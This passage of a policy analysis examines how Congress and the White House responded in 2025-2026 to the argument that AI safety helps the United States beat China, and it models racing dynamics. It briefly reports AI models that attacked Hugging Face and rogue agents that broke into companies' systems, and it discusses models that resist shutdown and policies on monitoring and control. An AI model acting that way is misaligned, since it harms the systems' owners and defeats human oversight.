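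Other senators have taken up the idea. A long draft bill from Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contains an AI evaluation program and an "obligation to participate", under the same headings that Hawley and Blumenthal used. The draft also contains rules on children's online safety, so senators could support it for reasons unrelated to China.

### What members say in hearings

Cruz's hearing of May 2025, "Winning the AI Race", was a poor test of the argument because all four witnesses were company executives. A month later the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official. This let advocates make their case to members whose main concern is China. But inviting them did not mean the committee agreed with them, and neither hearing led Congress to impose a duty on developers.

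The Senate Banking Committee's hearing of June 2026 shows more clearly what members mean by safety. The news agency IANS reported that both parties wanted stronger "safeguards" on AI to keep America's edge. The safeguards they agreed on were limits on selling chips to China, so they were not endorsing the strong claim. The chairman, Tim Scott, said the country "cannot afford to let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress could not stand by while AI's risks grew and "millions more American chips are sent to China". Several Republicans argued that tight restrictions on American companies could benefit Chinese competitors.

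Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told the hearing that no contest mattered more to America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Two weeks later, at an event on export controls, he called the contest a "moral race" (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at the same event that AI could create a superhero or a supervillain, depending on what people do. Mast was talking about which country gets the chips, though a safety advocate could say the same about alignment.

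John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has come closer to the advocates' position. He said in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race", according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This is the weak claim, that guardrails need not hurt America's position in the race. He did not say that they would help America win.

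All this evidence is anecdotal. Reporters choose striking quotations, and members who speak about AI may care about it more than their colleagues. Nobody appears to have published a survey of members of Congress or their staff on the competitiveness case. A useful survey would measure whether they think compulsory testing would lengthen the American lead, shorten it or make no difference. It would keep the answers anonymous, since a Republican may not want to contradict the President in public.

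### The fight over state laws

Congress has voted on AI regulation most clearly when deciding whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 Cruz and other Republicans tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

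Supporters of pre-emption say that companies cannot beat China while they follow fifty sets of rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this argument in March 2026, when he called for a single national framework and said that constant shifts in policy run against the national interest (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*). He said America would win if government "resists the siren song of control" and industry acts as a patriotic partner.

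Opponents of overriding state AI laws can also appeal to competition with China. If Congress overrode those laws without replacing them, developers would no longer be bound by laws such as California's SB 53, which includes some security requirements. Advocates who believe that model theft threatens the American lead should want those requirements to stay until Congress passes better ones.

The 99 votes do not show that senators found this convincing. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear it would fail. Senators also had reasons unconnected with China to protect state laws on issues such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The vote does show that the threat of losing to China was not enough to make the Senate give up state regulation.

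CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. It covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in estimating the cost of testing frontier models.

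Since the vote, supporters of pre-emption have relied on the executive branch, obtaining an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Congress, pre-emption is now offered in exchange for federal safety duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

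The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he wants states to keep their powers over most other harms.

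In November Trahan proposed turning the pre-emption clause into a "floor", so that a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. This would please states with strict laws, but companies could still face different rules in different places, which they wanted Congress to end. If a bargain over pre-emption produces a federal duty, it will be hard to know how many members voted for the duty itself and how many accepted it in order to override the states.

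### After the incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Legislative proposals multiplied over the next two months, though some, including the FRONTIER Act, were already under way. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describe several of the proposals.

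| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require outside audits and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make developers keep a way to shut their systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown in some emergencies |
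| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Have NIST write standards for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists |
| Senate leaders' draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Make developers show that they take reasonable care; let the government block unsafe models, with a role for the courts |

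The proposals would affect the U.S. lead to very different degrees. A company can build a shutdown mechanism without delaying a release by much, and standards for AI agents might not delay it at all. The Sanders–Casar pause would reduce the lead far more. The 2024 bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days just to set up an office, and a pause of that length would use up most of a seven-month lead unless China also slowed down. Supporters of the pause think the danger justifies it, so they do not need to argue that it would help the United States compete.

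Cruz's role in the Senate talks is the most surprising change. The chairman had wanted to "outrace" China without burdening developers, but he was now discussing a duty of care. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The draft would also override state laws on certain AI risks, as Cruz had long wanted. He may have accepted the duty of care in exchange for that override, become alarmed by the incidents, or changed his mind about competition, but he has not said which.

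Pressure on Congress peaked in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone and the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. House Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed safeguards. He refused, and the House left for six weeks without acting. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes an interview in which he said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China."

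Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, reports that Johnson wanted "some guardrails" to keep AI from running away and would have called members back if they had a solution. He also raised two good reasons to avoid a hasty law: he thought the companies understood the technology better than Congress did, and he noted that they disagreed about what the guardrails should be.

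Johnson's warning about China is weaker, because he also said that AI companies could halt their work at any time. A two-month halt would set America back two months whether a company or Congress ordered it. He could answer that a company can start work again as soon as it fixes a problem, whereas a bad law might last for years. But that would be an argument for a law with an expiry date, which Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed.

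Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to protect the public by slowing AI development, the outcome Johnson feared. Neither leader argued that safety rules would help the United States beat China, although Jeffries could have used that argument to answer Johnson directly.

### Are measures against China easier to pass?

The bills to keep American chips from China have broader support. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, said at the Banking hearing that Congress should pass all three, and he praised the bipartisanship.

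*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December members were trying to attach parts of these bills to the annual defense bill. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions. Within about ten weeks, Johnson had both opposed emergency rules for developers in the name of beating China and supported restrictions on chip sales to China. Mast, a Republican, had published records showing that the Trump administration had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers.

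The pattern is real, but it has not yet produced a law. The three bills Feith praised in June were still pending in December. They also had two advantages that had little to do with how persuasive their supporters were. Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, and chip restrictions can conveniently be attached to it. A scandal in November over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, also gave members a new reason to act.

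The chip bills would also burden American companies. Nvidia would lose sales under a permanent ban, and the Chip Security Act would give chipmakers new technical duties. But the bills' main effect would fall on China. A ban on selling a particular chip is also easier for members to understand than a test for dangerous behavior in an AI model, which requires an office to run it and experts who agree on what counts as passing.

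If the chip restrictions become law, that will be strong evidence that Congress wants to protect the American lead, but weaker evidence that it cares about safety, because the restrictions do not require developers to use a longer lead to test their models.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Jeffries is set to become speaker in January. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The new majority therefore has a strong reason, independent of China, to regulate AI.

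Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may push ahead with a stricter FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Her new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which again reflects the weak claim by aiming to reduce AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

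Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. They may need many more, because Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, or about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members if every Democrat voted in favor. The competitiveness case has to win over these Republicans, and the weak claim may be enough for some of them. A senator who believes that a safety rule won't hurt the country in its contest with China can vote for it without believing that it will help America win.

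## How far have the White House and the national-security agencies been persuaded?

The executive branch can act on AI without waiting for Congress, and in 2026 it did so several times. Most of these measures were voluntary for AI companies, and President Trump repeatedly cited America's lead over China as a reason to do less.

After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, developers no longer had to report basic safety information to the government. Trump kept Biden's export controls on chips and the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and he left the 2024 memorandum on military AI in force until June 2026. None of these required American developers to make their models safer.

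### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said earlier officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute tested models only if their developers agreed.

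Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for dangerous abilities and write guidelines on AI security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with foreign ones, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

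The list does not mention loss of human control. It tells CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI, yet the models that broke into companies' systems in 2026 were American.

Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the safety group ARI, MacKenzie described it as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought it marked a turn from reducing long-term risks toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks partly supports both views. Most of the testing continued, but the government now justified it as a service to American industry and a defense against rivals.

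CAISI has had trouble doing even this work. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, less than half of the $25 million that Scott Alexander assumed a single large company would spend on testing. The article mentions departures but gives no budget or staff numbers from before the center was renamed, so it doesn't show whether the center shrank.

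The Commerce Department hired a new director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its test results. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the center's staff, who were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money.

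### The AI Action Plan

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly treats regulation as an obstacle. It tells agencies to look for rules that hold AI back and discourages them from sending AI funding to states with burdensome AI laws.

The plan also accepts parts of the competitiveness case. It calls for CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks and for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Its clearest overlap with safety advocates is on interpretability, research into why a model produces a particular output. The plan argues that models are hard to use in defense because nobody can reliably predict what they will do, and that solving this would let the United States use them more fully. This is the strong claim, and Jake Sullivan had made much the same argument nine months earlier.

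Trump said at the plan's launch that AI could bring bad as well as good. "We want to have rules, but they have to be smart," he said. Egan and colleagues quoted him with approval and called the plan an ambitious foundation. They also noted that many of its proposals still needed legal authority, detailed rules and money. The plan assigned safety work to agencies and researchers but placed no safety duties on the companies that build frontier models.

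### The voluntary review of new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the departing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting that month to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it, according to Fortune (2026). In May CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models before release, California Insider reported.

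The White House then prepared an executive order to set up a voluntary review of frontier models. It invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May but canceled it about three hours beforehand. Trump said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Lawfare. Fortune (2026) reports that technology executives and investors had lobbied against the order, although much of Trump's movement favors regulating AI.

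The review Trump objected to was voluntary for companies. That day he rejected even the weak claim that safety measures need not harm America's position.

Twelve days later he signed a version of the order. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with each model, but the final one allowed up to 30, which removed much of the possible delay for companies that take part. The law firm A&O Shearman calls this a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions.

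*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

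The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, points out that the review could miss a danger if major developers refuse to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find it.

The administration soon showed that it could also compel a developer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

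Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Safety researchers use the word differently. A model could be perfectly aligned in their sense but not in Lutnick's, for instance if it helped a foreign customer compete with an American company.

The directive may also make the review feel less voluntary. Developers have seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market, which gives them a good reason to show officials their next models early.

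On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it could still publish the rules. Tests will do little to reassure foreign buyers who cannot see the rules.

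### Safeguards without brakes

Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework that would speed up AI innovation while providing safeguards, and that it was aiming for "the optimal growth rate". He also warned that letting the large labs achieve regulatory capture, or control of the rules meant to restrain them, would "stop innovation", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

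Vance had made a similar point in Paris. The two arguments share a weakness, which is that the main proposals would apply only to the largest developers.

Bessent wanted more open models as a remedy. He also said that Chinese developers "distill" American models, "which is a polite scientific word for steal". These positions are in tension, because publishing a model's weights gives a Chinese lab far more than distilling it would. He also defended chip restrictions, which suit a contest to build the best models, whereas open models suit a contest over worldwide use.

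On 29 September Trump signed the White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give it some.

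Three days earlier Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He seems to see no conflict between that promise and the accord, which calls for companies to monitor their models but not for a slowdown. If an auditor finds a serious fault, though, a company could still have little choice but to delay a release.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal policy on AI, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders he named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should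 do about them. It will also review how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and how they could respond under their existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

Explaining the group's purpose to the Wall Street Journal, Clayton said, "Being first will better enable us to address those risks" (quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Safety advocates argue the reverse, that safety will help America stay ahead. Both could be true, but an official who believes only Clayton's version has no reason to accept even a short delay for testing.

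*DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* (Novak) reports that the Justice Department created its own task force in November to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

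| Date in 2026 | Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on reviewing new models | Federal agencies |
| 5 June | NSPM-11 | Military and intelligence agencies, and their suppliers through contracts |
| 12 June | Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, until 30 June |
| 3 August | Framework for testing hacking abilities | No developer, unless it chooses to take part |
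| 29 September | White House accord | Nobody, legally |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | No developer |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | Nobody, legally |

Only the export directive forced a developer to withdraw a model, and it lasted 18 days.

### Security professionals outside government

Egan and her colleagues at CNAS go further than the administration. They call risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it", and say that companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentive to manage threats to national security. They want the government to fund CAISI properly and put it in charge of coordinating federal work on AI risks. They also want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers.

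Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who testified to the House China committee in June 2025, takes a hard line on China and also worries deeply about losing control of AI. In his May 2025 talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall 2025), he described two races, one with China for economic and military supremacy and the other by humanity to keep control of superintelligence. "We must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second," he said.

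He proposed stricter export controls, faster military adoption of AI and less bureaucracy, and officials have since done much of this. He also wanted the government to fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project and to run classified tests for loss of control. He included loss of control in an argument about beating China, so the administration could have included it too.

Other security professionals, such as the former officials David Feith and Tarun Chhabra, have concentrated on keeping chips from China. The controls they support would not require any developer to test a model. Someone can support both these controls and safety work at home, as Beall does, but politicians who want to look tough on China can adopt the controls without adopting safety rules.

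Security scholars disagree even about whether speed is dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She says a faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. If Kreps is right, a safety rule that slows development could harm security by prolonging the dangerous period. But her argument depends on openness as well as speed, and the White House has kept its testing framework secret.

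These papers, reports and talks show which arguments people are making but not how many professionals accept each one. The editors chose the scholars for their different perspectives, so an even split among them would not mean that the profession is evenly split. The war games run by Rivera and by Payne do not show what officials believe either, because they used language models in place of leaders and measured how the models behaved.

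### Did the argument or the events persuade officials?

The timing suggests that the 2026 models influenced the administration more than the competitiveness argument did. Sullivan had made that argument in 2024, and the Action Plan had accepted parts of it in July 2025, but the administration prepared its review only after Mythos appeared. The law firm Lewis Brisbois also names new frontier models as the catalyst for the order. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finished the testing framework weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies. The Associated Press reports that another series of policy changes came after the Anthropic researcher's resignation in September.

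Timing alone can't show what officials were thinking. Advocates had spent years explaining what dangerous models might do, which may have helped officials understand Mythos. The institute those advocates had supported also gave the government people who knew how to test it. But Trump's explanation in May is the best direct evidence of how he thinks about the lead, and he cited the lead as a reason not to act.

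The administration has put more effort into cybersecurity than into safety testing. The June order also created a clearinghouse where the government and industry share information about software flaws, and required agencies to strengthen their own defenses within 30 days. These steps respond directly to what Mythos could do. If the administration believed safety testing would help it beat China, it would probably give its testing center a bigger budget and a permanent director.

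### What was lost in translation

The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as encoding human values in models, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. The June order, for example, defines a covered model by its hacking abilities, so it leaves out models that could help design a biological weapon or that resist being shut down, unless they are also good at hacking. CAISI can test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the 30-day review does not require testing for them.

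Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter favors secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence so that people don't have to take AI's outputs on trust. Such evidence would also help the competitiveness case because it could persuade foreign customers as well as Americans.

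Loss of control is missing from CAISI's 2025 list of tasks but appears in policies from 2026. NSPM-11 requires military and intelligence AI to be controllable. Under the December deadlines, the companies that signed the accord will announce how they will monitor "the alignment of models" so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. "Alignment" here means what researchers mean by it, and the monitoring addresses what went wrong at Hugging Face.

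The companies' promises will be difficult to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, says that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The companies will hire their own auditors, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

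## How could arguing for safety in national-security terms make the race worse?

Washington has embraced competition with China more readily than the safety work that advocates attached to it. Some critics think this makes arguing for safety on competitive grounds harmful as well as ineffective. An advocate who tells officials that safety will help them beat China also implies that beating China is what matters, which may lead both countries to rush AI development even more.

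### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure. AI can easily create this problem because the same model can be used for both defense and attack. A model that can find flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in Chinese software, and officials in Beijing can't tell which use Washington intends.

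*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) points out that Chinese leaders also hear the arguments meant for Washington. American companies say that whoever leads in AI may gain a permanent advantage. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have good reason to do whatever it takes to catch up or to stop the American effort. After the United States restricted chip exports, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. But this was China's third round of such investment in a decade, so it would probably have spent some of the money anyway.

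Werner's worst case is that China concludes it cannot compete and tries to disrupt the production of advanced chips or take Taiwan by force. Arbel and Tokson also worry that a country might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if it thought its rival was about to acquire an AI weapon that could neutralize its defenses. They doubt such a weapon would work against China, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, but a mistaken belief that it would work could still start a war.

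Only some of the measures in the competitiveness case should alarm China. More dependable military AI makes American forces more dangerous to China, and export controls are meant to hurt Chinese industry. But securing American data centers and preventing accidents in the United States do China no harm. An advocate who presents all of these as ways to beat China makes the harmless measures look hostile too.

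### A belief that makes itself true

Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. American politicians who think they are in a race spend more and regulate less. Chinese leaders see this and speed up, which the Americans can then cite as proof that they were right. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

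The missile race of the 1950s shows how exaggerated claims about a rival can speed up a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own intercontinental missiles. By the time Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States kept building and had over 1,000 by 1965. Chinese progress in AI is real, so the comparison applies only to exaggerated claims about it, but the missile race suggests that correcting a false belief may not stop a race that it started.

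Game theory helps explain when beliefs matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology. If the danger is low, they race. If it is intermediate, there are two equilibria, one where both firms race and one where both pace themselves. In both cases, neither firm gains by changing course alone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a simpler example, in which two players each choose to develop AI either always safely or always unsafely. If an unsafe player has less than about a 52 percent chance of losing everything, both players choose to be unsafe. Above 92 percent, both choose to be safe. In between, each does best by copying what it expects the other to do, so a speech that changes expectations can change the outcome. These percentages depend on the payoffs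 in the game and don't measure how dangerous real AI is. If the real risk lies outside the middle range, talk of a race may make little difference.

### Secrecy and joint safety work

Guarding the American lead requires secrecy, which makes it harder to work with China on safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, argues that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Another, by Jeffrey Ding, examines American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

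AI researchers could face the same difficulty, because an American might have to reveal how a model works to show Chinese colleagues how to stop it from escaping. Other safety methods are easier to share, and a company can publish them while keeping its model weights secure. But the strictest security levels that RAND describes might limit researchers' travel and communication, which would make even harmless exchanges difficult.

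The United States could accept this downside and still lose its secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two.

Secrecy can also make a race less intense. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried to respond and put its own satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build any, because they didn't know how far behind they were. A company that keeps quiet about a powerful new model might likewise avoid provoking competitors, but outsiders would find it harder to check that the model is safe.

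### What happens to the word "safety"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group, make a different complaint, and they blame AI safety organizations as well as AI companies. In traditional safety engineering, society decides how much risk to accept, and engineers must then show that a system stays below that limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and let others decide which to accept.

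Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have taken over that decision, using a supposed arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to justify putting unproven systems into military use. Terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" still sound rigorous but now require less proof. Their remedy is difficult to put into practice because engineers can estimate how often a valve fails much better than how often a general-purpose model will do something disastrous. But their criticism of the race argument doesn't depend on solving that problem. If losing to China would be intolerable, an official can use the threat to excuse almost any risk.

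They don't claim that "safety" has come to mean protection from China, but American policy has some examples of this. At one Senate hearing, the "safeguards" both parties agreed on were limits on selling chips to China.

The change is incomplete, since NSPM-11 and the White House accord both still address loss of control. The competitiveness case is only one possible cause, and the administration's complaints about censorship are another. Still, a member of Congress who has voted to stop Chinese theft may sincerely believe that the vote took care of AI safety.

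### Hostility and the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

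A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower lets it win, the follower's expected payoff is

s × (1 − e)

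To overtake, the follower has to give up enough safety to cancel the lead. It would win with safety just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. It therefore has no reason to overtake if

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ / e)

The lead is measured as a fraction of the delay that full safety would cause a developer. If that delay were 35 months, for example, a seven-month lead would count as 0.2.

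| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Rhetoric doubles enmity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Rhetoric doubles enmity and security doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Security doubles the lead without adding enmity | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, making the competitiveness case makes AI safer if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity, and more dangerous if enmity grows by the larger percentage. The best result comes from improving security without antagonizing anyone. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose full safety.

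Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the enmity of the team that is behind. So while the United States leads, American speeches make American developers less careful only if the speeches make China more afraid of an American victory.

But the leading company's closest rival may be American. The best American companies often overtake one another within weeks, so each has a much smaller lead over its nearest American rival than over China. Even if China were friendly, a company could do little safety work without losing that lead. China would still matter if politicians cited it as a reason not to pass a law making all the American companies slow down together.

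### Luck and desperate followers

The team with the higher score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. As m grows, luck matters less and the leader's safety approaches the earlier formula. For two equally capable states, their model gives

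s = min(1, 2 / (m × e))

The earlier formula gives no safety when the two states are evenly matched. When luck is added and m is set to 5, evenly matched states would choose full safety at an enmity of 0.4 and a safety level of 0.5 at an enmity of 0.8. A leading state that might lose must also consider how bad losing would be, so in this version American fear of China directly reduces American caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger, because it makes cutting corners on safety seem more likely to succeed.

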